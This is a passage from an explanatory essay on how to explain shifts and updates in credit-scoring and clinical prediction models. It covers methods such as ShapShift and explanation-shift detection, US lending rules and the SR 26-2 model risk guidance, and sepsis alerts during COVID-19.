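Counts can mislead as well. Of every 100 applicants, 18 now are people with short credit histories who get a loan, compared with 8 last year. If the total number of applications hasn't changed, the lender can truthfully say that it lends to more than twice as many people with short histories, even though it refuses a larger share of those who apply.

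### How ShapShift finds the groups

In this example, somebody already knew to look at credit history. *SHAPSHIFT*, by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, describes a method from J.P. Morgan's AI research group that finds the relevant groups automatically. The method starts from a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test is a *split node*, and each path ends in a *leaf* that holds a prediction.

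The lender's model could be a tree with three tests. The first separates short credit histories from longer ones. Applicants with short histories then need an income above some threshold, which 40 per cent had last year and 30 per cent have this year. The others need debts below some limit, and 65 per cent meet this condition in both years. ShapShift works in three steps:

1. For each split node, measure what share of the applicants who reach it pass its test, once in the old population and once in the new one.
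2. For every combination of old and new shares, multiply the shares along each path to get the proportion of applicants at each leaf, and from these the average prediction.
3. Calculate the Shapley value of each share from these averages.

Three shares give eight combinations. The share that meets the debt limit has not changed, so it gets zero, and the other two get −12 and −4 as before. The −4 now means, more specifically, that fewer of the applicants with short histories earn enough. For a single tree, the contributions always add up to the whole change, because the average prediction depends only on these shares.

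Bewley and colleagues call the shares *subgroup conditional probabilities*. The shares are a less obvious choice than each final group's percentage of all applicants, but those percentages cannot change one at a time. For example, refused applicants with short histories rose from 12 to 42 per cent of the total. If the lender changes only that figure, the four groups add up to 130 per cent, so it has to shrink the other three, and there is no uniquely correct way to do that. When Bewley and colleagues shrank the other groups in proportion, the calculation still attributed part of the change to a group that made up 25 per cent of both populations.

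### Forests and neural networks

*Ensembles*, which combine the predictions of many trees, are more common in practice than single trees. The shares in one tree don't determine an ensemble's average prediction, because applicants at the same leaf of that tree can reach different leaves of the others. ShapShift therefore adds one more factor, the ensemble's average prediction at each leaf of the chosen tree, and changes all these averages from their old values to their new ones at once. The Shapley value of this factor is the unexplained part of the shift. The program repeats the calculation for every tree and keeps the tree with the smallest unexplained part.

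In the loan example, a tree that tested only credit history would attribute 12 points of the 16-point fall to the mix and leave the other 4, a quarter of the fall, unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the unexplained share ranged from 0.4 per cent for the best tree to 31.2 per cent for the worst.

For a neural network, the program grows a separate small tree, called a *surrogate*. Surrogates usually imitate the network's predictions as closely as possible, but this can work badly for explaining a shift. Bewley and colleagues instead choose tests that make the network's average prediction at each leaf as similar as possible in the two populations, so that changes in the share of the population reaching each leaf explain most of the shift. With ten leaves on a diabetes dataset, this reduced the unexplained part of the shift from 73 to 8.1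 per cent. The improvement was moderate on home equity loan data published by the credit-scoring company FICO.

The main experiment used US census data to predict outcomes such as people's income and employment. Bewley and colleagues compared 50 random pairs of states and years on each of five prediction tasks, for a total of 250 shifts. With only seven shares per explanation, the unexplained part averaged less than 6 per cent for every type of model. They also reweighted the old data so that one share at a time matched its new value, and compared the effect on the average prediction with that share's Shapley value. The median correlation was above 0.998, compared with 0.875 and 0.755 for two adapted methods that pair similar people from the two populations. This check resembles the calculation behind the Shapley values, so a high correlation is partly to be expected. The small unexplained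 part is better evidence that a few groups can account for most of a shift.

### What the shares leave open

The result also depends on which tree supplies the groups. Suppose a model approves only people with both a steady job and a clean repayment record. Last year half of the applicants had steady jobs. Half of those with steady jobs had clean records, as did half of those without, so the model approved 25 per cent of applicants. This year 80 per cent have steady jobs. Half of them have clean records and nobody else does, so the model approves 40 per cent.

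A tree that tests for the job first attributes all 15 points to the rise in steady jobs, because half of the people with such jobs still have clean records. A tree that tests the record first makes the same decision about every applicant, but attributes −7.5 points to the fall in clean records, from 50 to 40 per cent of applicants, and +22.5 to the rise in steady jobs among people with clean records. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that a factor's contribution depends on the other factors in the analysis, and recommend always presenting all the factors together.

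The shares also don't explain why the population changed. In one test, a tree's predicted rate of public health coverage rose by 6 points between two samples, and ShapShift attributed 4.2 of them to a fall in the proportion of disabled people who lived in Alaska, from 78 to 29 per cent. The proportion fell because Bewley and colleagues had built the two samples from different mixtures of states, not because anyone had moved. A lender could similarly conclude that the public's finances had worsened when, say, a new comparison website had begun sending it younger customers. Using a surrogate adds a further risk, since it may split on an input that the neural network never uses but that is correlated with one it does use.

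### Monitoring before borrowers repay

ShapShift starts from a change in the average prediction, but that average can stay the same while the applicants change. A lender also cannot quickly check whether its model still works, because it learns which borrowers repay only after months or years, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) propose monitoring the explanations of a model's predictions in the meantime. Two of the five researchers work at Schufa, a German credit bureau.

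In Mougan and colleagues' simplest example, a score is the sum of two independent inputs. In the old data, the first input is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The scores have the same triangular distribution both times, running from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2. The paper calls this distribution uniform, but the error doesn't affect its argument.

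The explanations do change. SHAP, the attribution tool they use, measures an input's contribution against a baseline, here the average in the old data. The first input's contribution used to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and now lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The second's has fallen to between −1.5 and −0.5. A lender would see something similar if its applicants had higher incomes but shorter credit histories than before, and the two effects cancelled out. Its approval rate would stay the same, but it would be lending to different people for different reasons.

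To detect such a shift, Mougan and colleagues calculate the contributions for new applications and for old ones that were not in the model's training data. They then train a second, simple model to tell the old contributions from the new ones, and test it on cases not used to train it. If it does better than guessing, that is a sign of a shift, and its coefficients show which inputs now contribute differently.

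The detector doesn't respond to changes in inputs that the model doesn't use, because their contribution is always zero. It can also respond to changes in the relationships between inputs. In one experiment, two inputs kept their individual distributions but became increasingly correlated. The detector's measure had a correlation of 0.99 with the strength of that relationship, compared with 0.01 for a standard test that compares inputs one at a time.

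However, simpler methods were nearly as good at detection. In the same experiment, one way of comparing the predictions themselves scored 0.97. When Mougan and colleagues added a growing proportion of people from a racial group missing from the training data, the one-at-a-time test scored 0.99 and the detector 0.98, which was not a significant difference. A stronger reason to use the detector is that it shows which inputs to investigate. The researchers trained a model on 2014 data from California to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied it to people in several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The explanations changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the main difference was in how place of birth affected the predictions.

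Some of the most dangerous changes for a lender do not affect the model's explanations. If a recession makes people with the same incomes and debts more likely to default, but the applications look the same as before, the model produces the same scores for the same reasons. Statisticians call this kind of change *concept shift*. Mougan and colleagues say that their method cannot detect it without outcome data or predict whether accuracy will fall. Once repayment data arrive, the lender can train a second model on them and compare its explanations with those of the first. In a simulation where the outcome changed from x₁² × x₂ to x₁ × x₂², the distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions all looked the same, but the explanations of the two models differed.

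### When the model changes

A lender that replaces its model can run both versions on the same applications and count how many decisions differ, but this doesn't show which inputs the new model treats differently. *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to show this for models that learn continuously. It uses *permutation feature importance*, which measures how much a model relies on an input such as salary by shuffling the salaries among the applicants and recording how much accuracy the model loses.

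Their program stores a reference version of the model and monitors the accuracy of the current one. When the accuracy changes significantly, it collects a batch of new cases and estimates how often the two versions disagree. If they disagree often enough, it shows the user how much each input's importance has risen or fallen. This threshold keeps users from receiving an explanation after every minor fluctuation.

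Muschalik and colleagues tested the program on 20,000 simulated loan applications with nine inputs. Two thirds of the way through, they changed the basis for granting loans from age and salary to age and education. The program detected the change and correctly showed that salary had become less important and education more important. It also showed a large fall in the importance of sales commission, which neither rule used. In the simulation, only people with salaries of at least 75,000 received commission, so the old model had learned to use it as a clue to salary. The result describes the model fairly, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a description of the lending rule. Commission also affects the measured importance of salary, because a model that still has the commission loses less accuracy when the salaries are shuffled.

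Variable importance can also differ between two models for reasons that have little to do with the data. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025), in *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, note that equally good models of the same data can rely on different variables. They therefore measure importance across many nearly optimal models of each dataset, then look for the records whose removal would make the two datasets' importances most similar. This gives an auditor actual cases to examine rather than a list of percentages.

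For a single applicant, an auditor could use Hemmat and Fatemi's method, which subtracts each input's contribution under the old model from its contribution under the new one. It measures a contribution by replacing the input with a baseline value and recording how far the score drops. Their preprint should be read with caution because it still contains stray citation codes from a text generator, and none of its experiments involves lending. The method's main weakness is that the differences in contributions may not add up to the change in the score. Suppose the old score is income + savings, the new score is 2 × income × savings, and the baseline is zero. An applicant with 1 unit of each scores 2 under both models. Removing either input lowers the old score by 1 and the new score by 2. The method therefore gives +1 for income and +1 for savings, a total of +2, although her score hasn't changed.

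The problem is smaller for models without such interactions, like logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and has long been common in credit scoring. In Hemmat and Fatemi's experiments, the sum differed from the change in output by an average of 0.53 units for logistic regression, compared with 29.6 for random forests.

### Does the baseline decide the answer?

Critics of feature attribution often object that it only approximates a model and that its results depend on the choice of baseline. The loan applicant from the earlier example shows how serious the second problem can be. Her income is 4 and her debt is 2.5. The old model, 2 × income − debt, gives her a score of 5.5, and the new one, 1.5 × income − 2 × debt, gives her 1. One analyst measures her contributions from zero, and another from an average applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1.

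| Change from old to new model | Baseline of zero | Baseline of average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income's contribution | −2 | +0.5 |
| Debt's contribution | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| Score of the baseline itself | 0 | −3.5 |
| Total | −4.5 | −4.5 |

With a baseline of zero, the new weight on income lowers her score by two points. With the average applicant as the baseline, the same change counts as half a point in her favour, because her income is below average and the new model puts less weight on it. Both analysts are correct, but the first explains why her score fell and the second explains why she is now further behind the average applicant. The lender refused her because her score fell below the pass mark, so the first explanation is the relevant one. But a lender could choose the second and tell her that the change in the income weight worked in her favour.

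The baseline also affects whether monitoring detects a shift. In Mougan and colleagues' example of the two swapped inputs, an analyst who recalculated the averages from the new data would find contributions between −0.5 and 0.5 for both inputs, as before, and would miss the shift. The baseline therefore has to stay fixed between comparisons, and it belongs in the records along with the model.

The choice of attribution tool can matter even more. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023), Meyer, Ley and colleagues trained neural networks on the home equity loan data, then retrained them after adding a little random noise to the data. They checked whether each applicant's five most influential inputs, and the direction of their influence, stayed the same after retraining. With SmoothGrad, which averages a model's sensitivity to each input over many slightly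 altered copies of the case, they stayed the same for 90 per cent of applicants. The figure was 9 per cent with one version of SHAP and 7 per cent with LIME.

An auditor who used SmoothGrad would conclude that retraining had hardly changed the reasons for decisions, while one who used LIME would conclude the opposite. SmoothGrad's high figure doesn't prove it is right, because a tool that listed the same five inputs for everybody would score 100 per cent.

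The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely only on the difference between two lists of contributions. It applies much less to the approval-rate table or the replay of an applicant's file, where every figure comes from actual decisions or from running the real model. ShapShift's results for a single tree are also exact, given the tree, and for other models its output includes the amount left unexplained. Feature contributions are still useful for deciding where to look. If they suggest that debt lowers scores more under the new model, the lender can check by rerunning both models with different amounts of debt.

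### Advice that stops working

Refused applicants often want to know what they should change before they apply again. Suppose an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 scored 4 under the old model, one point short of the pass mark. The lender could correctly have told her that she would pass with an income of 3.5. If she reached that income but reapplied after the lender had changed its model, she would score 1.25. Meyer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an applicant raises her income on the lender's advice, but a model update then makes her credit score the main obstacle.

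One remedy is to make the model change less. Meyer and colleagues derived an upper limit on how far a model's parameters move when developers continue training it on slightly different data:

change in parameters ≤ √(L × d / γ) + C

Here *d* is the distance between the old and new data, *L* measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in its inputs, γ is the strength of *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters during training, and *C* is a small constant. More weight decay therefore makes explanations steadier. Meyer and colleagues also recommend using smoother models and updating the existing model rather than training a new one from scratch. In their experiments, such choices reduced accuracy only slightly. But if the economy has really changed, a lender needs its model to change too, and old advice should no longer apply.

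Another remedy is to give advice that works under many models. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) consider all models that fit the data almost as well as the lender's current one. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere around the current model's parameters, and look for the smallest change that would get the applicant approved even by the least favourable model inside it. For a score that is a weighted sum of inputs, the condition is:

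current score − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x) ≥ pass mark

The square root is a safety margin. It grows with ε, the loss of fit that the lender is willing to consider, and is larger for an applicant *x* whose score the data determine less precisely, as measured by the matrix *H*. A larger margin means the applicant has to change more. In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 0.5 would pass under both the old and the new formula, but reaching those values is much harder than reaching an income of 3.5.

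Turbal and colleagues tested advice to applicants scored by neural networks on the FICO data, using three ways of generating alternative models. Their own advice worked for every applicant under every alternative model in all three tests. Advice from a rival method, T:Rex, worked under every alternative for 83 per cent of applicants when the researchers simply retrained the model, but for 1 per cent or fewer in the other two tests. Turbal and colleagues' advice also required changes that were 12 to 45 per cent smaller. On a German credit dataset, all the methods compared succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time, so the benefit depends heavily on the data. Their method's guarantee covers models that fit the current data about equally well, but not a lender raising its pass mark or retraining after a recession.

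Advice can also fail because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, give the example of a company that tells rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Activity there used to indicate skill, but applicants can fake it with automatic tools. Once many of them do, it no longer predicts skill, and the retrained model no longer raises an applicant's score for it. Advising them to get a master's degree is safer because studying makes people better programmers.

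König and colleagues simulated this process with a model of college admissions based on real grades. They let rejected applicants follow the advice, then retrained the model on data in which these applicants made up a third. When the advice was of two standard kinds, which look for the easiest way to change the model's prediction, the acceptance rate of those who had followed it fell by nearly 80 per cent. The rate did not fall when the advice aimed to improve applicants' actual qualifications. The researchers had deliberately made superficial changes easier than real improvement, and they did not test credit data, so the figure is not an estimate for lending. In theory, even advice to improve can fail, as in a constructed case where so many weaker candidates take a degree that it loses its value as a signal.

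König and colleagues advise organisations to recommend only changes that can improve a person's qualification. A lender, for example, would suggest paying off a debt rather than moving it to an account the model doesn't count. An applicant who has paid off the debt and is refused again will want to know whether the advice was wrong from the start or the model has changed since. The lender can answer only if it has kept both the advice and the version of the model the advice was based on.

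## US lending rules: reasons for refusal and the 2026 model risk guidance

A lender in the United States must tell applicants why it refused them. If the lender is a bank, supervisors also examine how it manages the model behind the refusal. Neither the disclosure duty nor the supervision requires a lender to tell an applicant why this year's decision differs from last year's, although together they cover much of the evidence the applicant would need to understand the change.

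### What a refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. A federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), implements it through Regulation B, which applies to banks and other lenders. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a refusal is an *adverse action*. The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give specific reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains.

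The lender cannot simply tell the applicant that she fell short of its pass mark or internal standards. It must disclose the principal reasons for the refusal, and according to the CFPB's official interpretation, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB thinks that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

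A letter that said "income" and "debt" would therefore be enough for the applicant whose score fell from 6 to 1. The lender would not have to mention that it had changed its formula, or that the old formula would still have approved her. She couldn't compare the letter with the reasons for last year's approval either, because lenders don't have to explain approvals.

The rule against citing internal standards makes sense for a single refusal, since every refused applicant has failed some standard, but it works less well for explaining why a decision changed. In the earlier example of a raised pass mark, the refusal required both the higher mark and the applicant's extra debt. The lender would probably comply with the rule by citing only the debt, but would break it by citing only the higher mark.

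### Choosing the principal reasons

The official interpretation accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons from a score. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which she scored furthest below the average of all applicants. These two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Suppose people who just pass the new formula, 1.5 × income − 2 × debt, have an average income of 6 and an average debt of 2, while the average applicant has an income of 5 and a debt of 1.

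| | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant (4, 2.5) | 6 | −5 |
| People who just pass (6, 2) | 9 | −4 |
| Average applicant (5, 1) | 7.5 | −2 |

Compared with people who just pass, she is 3 points behind on income and 1 point behind on debt, so income is the main reason. Compared with the average applicant, she is 1.5 points behind on income and 3 points behind on debt, so debt is the main reason. Both answers are lawful, and a lender that switched methods between two applications could give her different reasons without changing its model.

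### Cuts to existing credit

Regulation B comes closest to requiring an explanation of a change when a lender reduces a customer's existing credit. Closing an account or worsening its terms is an adverse action unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class. A bank that uses a new model to cut some customers' card limits must therefore give them reasons, but it does not have to if it cuts the limit on every card of that type.

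Customers who do get a notice receive only a list of factors. In Idaho, by contrast, the court rejected letters that did not explain why care budgets had fallen. In a discussion published by the law firm Troutman, lawyers recall that card customers have sued over notices after issuers cut their limits or closed their accounts. The CFPB supported some of these claims in court and issued an advisory opinion on the subject in 2022, which it withdrew in 2025. One of the lawyers, Lori Sommerfield, thought the opinion had not been very important.

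### The CFPB's withdrawn guidance

The CFPB also withdrew its two circulars on complex scoring models. In Circular 2022-03, it had said that lenders who used complex algorithms, including machine learning, still had to give specific reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it had warned lenders against relying on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not match the real ones. Both withdrawals took effect on 12 May 2025, according to the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

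In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce the burden on companies. It was also cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

The withdrawals did not change lenders' legal duty, because the circulars only interpreted the regulation. Much of Circular 2023-03 is also in the regulation itself. Appendix C, in a copy that the website CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, says that ticking the closest listed reason is not enough if the lender used a different one. For instance, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". But lenders now have less reason to expect the CFPB to act if they don't give the real reason.

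### Records the applicant can use

Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. A lender that approved someone last year and refuses her today should therefore still have the data from both decisions. The rule doesn't mention the model, so a lender could comply with it and still be unable to replay the old decision.

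Colorado will give loan applicants access to more information from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. This should help with errors in the data. But it would not show applicants how the model had changed since last year, because last year's approval would not have triggered any disclosure and the new weights are not data about the applicant.

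An applicant's federal rights also depend on how the lender obtained its data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that this applies when a lender refuses an applicant over her rental history. A lender that switches to a new source of rent records may therefore change both an applicant's score and how she can challenge it.

### What supervisors asked for from 2011

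Banks have a separate duty to manage their models safely. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

SR 11-7 centred on *validation*, a check by people independent of the model's developers. They examined whether the design, assumptions and data were sound. The bank then used *ongoing monitoring* to check that the model still suited its products, customers and markets, and that the software worked as intended. *Outcomes analysis* compared the model's predictions with actual results, for example the predicted number of defaults with the actual number.

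Several provisions of SR 11-7 dealt with changes to models. Supervisors expected banks to validate material changes, review every model at least once a year and keep an inventory showing when each model was last updated. Only approved people were to alter the code, and banks were to log every change so that auditors could check it. When developers adjusted a model, SR 11-7 recommended testing the old and new versions against the same real outcomes. If the new version did no better, it probably needed more work before it replaced the old one.

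A bank that did all this could tell an auditor when it started giving debt twice as much weight, who approved the change and whether the new weights predicted repayment better. It might still lack a working copy of the old model, because SR 11-7 did not explicitly require banks to keep one. The applicant would see none of these records, because supervisors' findings are confidential.

### What SR 26-2 kept and dropped

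On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation and the principle of *effective challenge*, under which competent and sufficiently independent experts criticise a model and have the standing to get it changed. It drops most of SR 11-7's specific provisions on changes.

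| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Design, monitoring and outcomes | The same three parts |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Material changes | Validate them | Changes affect when and how to validate |
| Changes to code | Approved people only, with an auditable log | No equivalent |
| Old and new versions | Test both against real outcomes | No equivalent |
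| Inventory | Includes date of last update | Enough information to understand the risks |
| Overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | Mentions adjustments as a possible response to poor performance |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone new to the model | "Adequate" |

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The new definition of a model covers only complex methods, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A credit score whose weights come from repayment data probably still counts as a model, but a policy of refusing everyone with a recent bankruptcy may not. If so, a bank could change many decisions by altering a rule that the guidance doesn't cover.

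SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A bank that wrongly refuses good borrowers loses some profit, but the definition does not directly cover the harm to the borrowers.

### Legal force

The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor management of models. An examiner who finds that a bank keeps no log of code changes therefore can't criticise it for departing from SR 26-2, but could criticise it if the missing log had contributed to an unsafe practice.

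This is less of a legal change than it seems, since SR 11-7 was also guidance. An OCC rule that CustomsMobile reproduces already barred examiners from issuing formal criticisms for non-compliance with guidance. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor, examiners nevertheless treated SR 11-7 as a checklist and issued formal criticisms for gaps such as missing validation documents. The vendor has an interest in making the change look large, but the agencies would hardly have needed such an explicit statement if banks had regarded the old guidance as optional.

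### Generative AI and the missing request for information

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for these systems. The OCC wrote in its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

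That request does not seem to have appeared. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned, and the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list no such request up to 2 December. In September the OCC asked for comments on proposed guidance about banks' suppliers, which is a separate project.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the agency's examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems. The title is the Trump administration's term for AI of all kinds. The framework covers credit decisions, and one of its 16 components is documentation and auditability. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank "may" document a system's purpose, data and permitted actions before deployment and again after a material change,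 and may adapt its checks to models that a supplier updates continuously. The framework sets no requirements or expectations for banks, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have not joined it.

If a bank replaced its credit score with a language model, the new model would thus fall under a non-binding framework for examiners instead of non-binding guidance for banks. The bank would still have the same duty to refused applicants, because Regulation B makes no exception for any kind of model.

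### The pandemic as a change of regime

In early 2020, a sudden change in economic conditions showed how much of a bank's forecast can depend on judgement. US unemployment rose from under 4 per cent in February to almost 15 per cent in April. Models of credit losses had been fitted to data from earlier recessions, in which people who lost their jobs often defaulted, and many now predicted implausibly large losses. But Congress had approved direct payments, higher unemployment benefits and the right to postpone payments on many mortgages. Banks overrode their models with manual adjustments called *overlays*. Defaults on many kinds of consumer loans then fell.

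Suppose a bank's model predicts a loss rate of half the unemployment rate. With unemployment at 4 per cent it predicts losses of 2 per cent, and at 14 per cent it predicts 7 per cent. The managers expect government aid to reduce losses, so they subtract 4 points from the 7 per cent prediction and forecast 3 per cent. Actual losses are 1.8 per cent.

If the bank has recorded each step, a supervisor can explain exactly why the forecast rose from 2 to 3 per cent. Unemployment added 5 percentage points, the managers subtracted 4, and the model did not change. The order of the steps doesn't affect this split, because the managers subtracted a fixed amount. If they had cut the forecast by a percentage, the order would matter, as it did in the loan example.

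The record can't show whether the managers were right for the reasons they gave. Losses of 1.8 per cent fit the theory that aid let people pay their debts, but also the theory that postponed payments delayed the defaults. The bank can rerun its model with a different unemployment rate, but it can't observe what losses would have been if Congress had not acted in 2020.

The meaning of the data had also changed. Under the relief law, lenders that let borrowers postpone payments generally had to keep reporting those borrowers as up to date if they had been up to date before the postponement. A clean record from 2020 could therefore belong to someone who had paid or had been allowed to postpone payment. Without the dates and terms of the relief, a supervisor could not tell which.

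Following SR 11-7's advice on overrides would have been risky here. It treated overrides that consistently improved on a model's predictions as a sign that the model needed rebuilding. The managers in the example did improve on the model, since their 3 per cent was closer to the actual 1.8 than the model's 7. But a model rebuilt on 2020 data might learn that unemployment hardly affects defaults, and it would then underestimate losses in a recession without similar aid. The bank would do better to keep the old model, record the overlay and note when the reason for it ended.

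### Principles or fixed requirements

The pandemic supports part of the case for principles. A yearly review would have come too late for most banks in April 2020, and a ban on using revised models before full validation could have left them with worse ones. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may urgently need an unvalidated model, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also argue that controls that suit one bank may not suit another. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* adds that the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models, whereas the old guidance was designed to reduce the risk of using bad ones.

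The critics' main complaint is that the agencies left a gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework suited language models poorly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. The essay predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its AI. Examiners were already asking in routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Banks then have to guess which answers will satisfy the examiners.

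Examiners may also find it harder to act on a bad answer. In August 2026 the OCC announced a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and formal criticisms. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, the related changes are meant to focus on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or compliance with the law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called for regulators to scrap policies that raise the threshold for criticism, because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

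The case for flexibility is strongest for validation, which is expensive and should depend on what a model does. It is much weaker for the log of changes, because a bank can validate a neglected model later but can't reliably reconstruct who altered the code two years ago. Once a missing log contributes to a material problem, the evidence an examiner needs no longer exists.

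## Hospital prediction models: sepsis alerts, retraining and pre-approved updates

Hospitals use prediction models to warn staff about patients who may be getting worse. Many of these models are designed to detect *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat within hours. Patients rarely know that a model has scored them, so a nurse or doctor usually has to make sense of a changed result, often while other patients are waiting.

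### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use. It gives each patient a score and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the university paused them. The university's first COVID-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier.

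Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They used the same alert threshold at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so differences in hospitals' settings could not distort the comparison.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
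|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. The proportion of patients with an alert generally rose in the larger hospitals and varied more in the smaller ones.

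Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients. That alone would have raised the proportion, but not to 21 per cent. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would come to only 14 per cent. The timing also suggests another cause, because between the second and third weeks after the first case, the number of patients fell by only 3 per cent while alerts rose by 31 per cent.

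### What the alert counts leave open

The extra alerts may have been correct. COVID-19 patients were often very ill, and more than a quarter of those in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died. But signs of COVID-19 may also have set off alerts in patients who did not have the kind of sepsis the model was built to find. Or hospitals may have changed how they tested patients. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that learns to associate sepsis with doctors' orders for lactate tests. If the hospital then tells doctors to order the test more often, the model becomes less accurate even though the patients are the same.

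Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so they could not tell these explanations apart. They mention a loss of accuracy from distribution shift only as a possible cause. Later accounts can be more definite than the evidence allows. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, for example, reports that a widely used sepsis system had to be switched off during the pandemic because it "could not adapt to changing patient demographics".

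The number of alerts is a poor guide to accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated a sepsis model on about 32,000 hospital stays, 3.3 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 62 per cent of the stays with sepsis and 12.4 per cent of the others, which made six false alerts for every true one. If those rates stayed the same, the total number of alerts would double only if sepsis affected almost a third of all stays. A doubling would therefore probably mean that the model had also begun to flag more patients without sepsis. The rates for Epic's model may differ, but the same calculation would apply.

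Many false alerts in April 2020 would not prove that the model had got worse either, because it may have produced many before. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* describes an earlier test in which a widely used commercial sepsis model did much worse than its developer had claimed. To show a decline, a hospital would have to check which patients in each period actually had sepsis, using the same definition. It would also need to know whether the vendor had changed the model in between.

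Michigan could reasonably pause the alerts without knowing the cause. Nurses who lack time to respond gain little from even a correct alert, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly for bacterial infections. But the hospital would need to know the cause to decide what to do next. It could add staff or create a separate procedure for COVID-19 if the alerts were correct, retrain the model if they were false, or remove the test from the model's inputs if the cause was a new testing policy.

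When researchers do have outcomes, they can measure the loss of accuracy directly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 to patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. Of every 100 later patients, about 11 would have sepsis. Compared with its performance in the earlier period, the model would miss one more of those 11 and raise seven more false alarms among the other 89. The comparison shows how much worse the model performed, but not which change in the patients or their care was responsible.

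### Dividing lost accuracy among its causes

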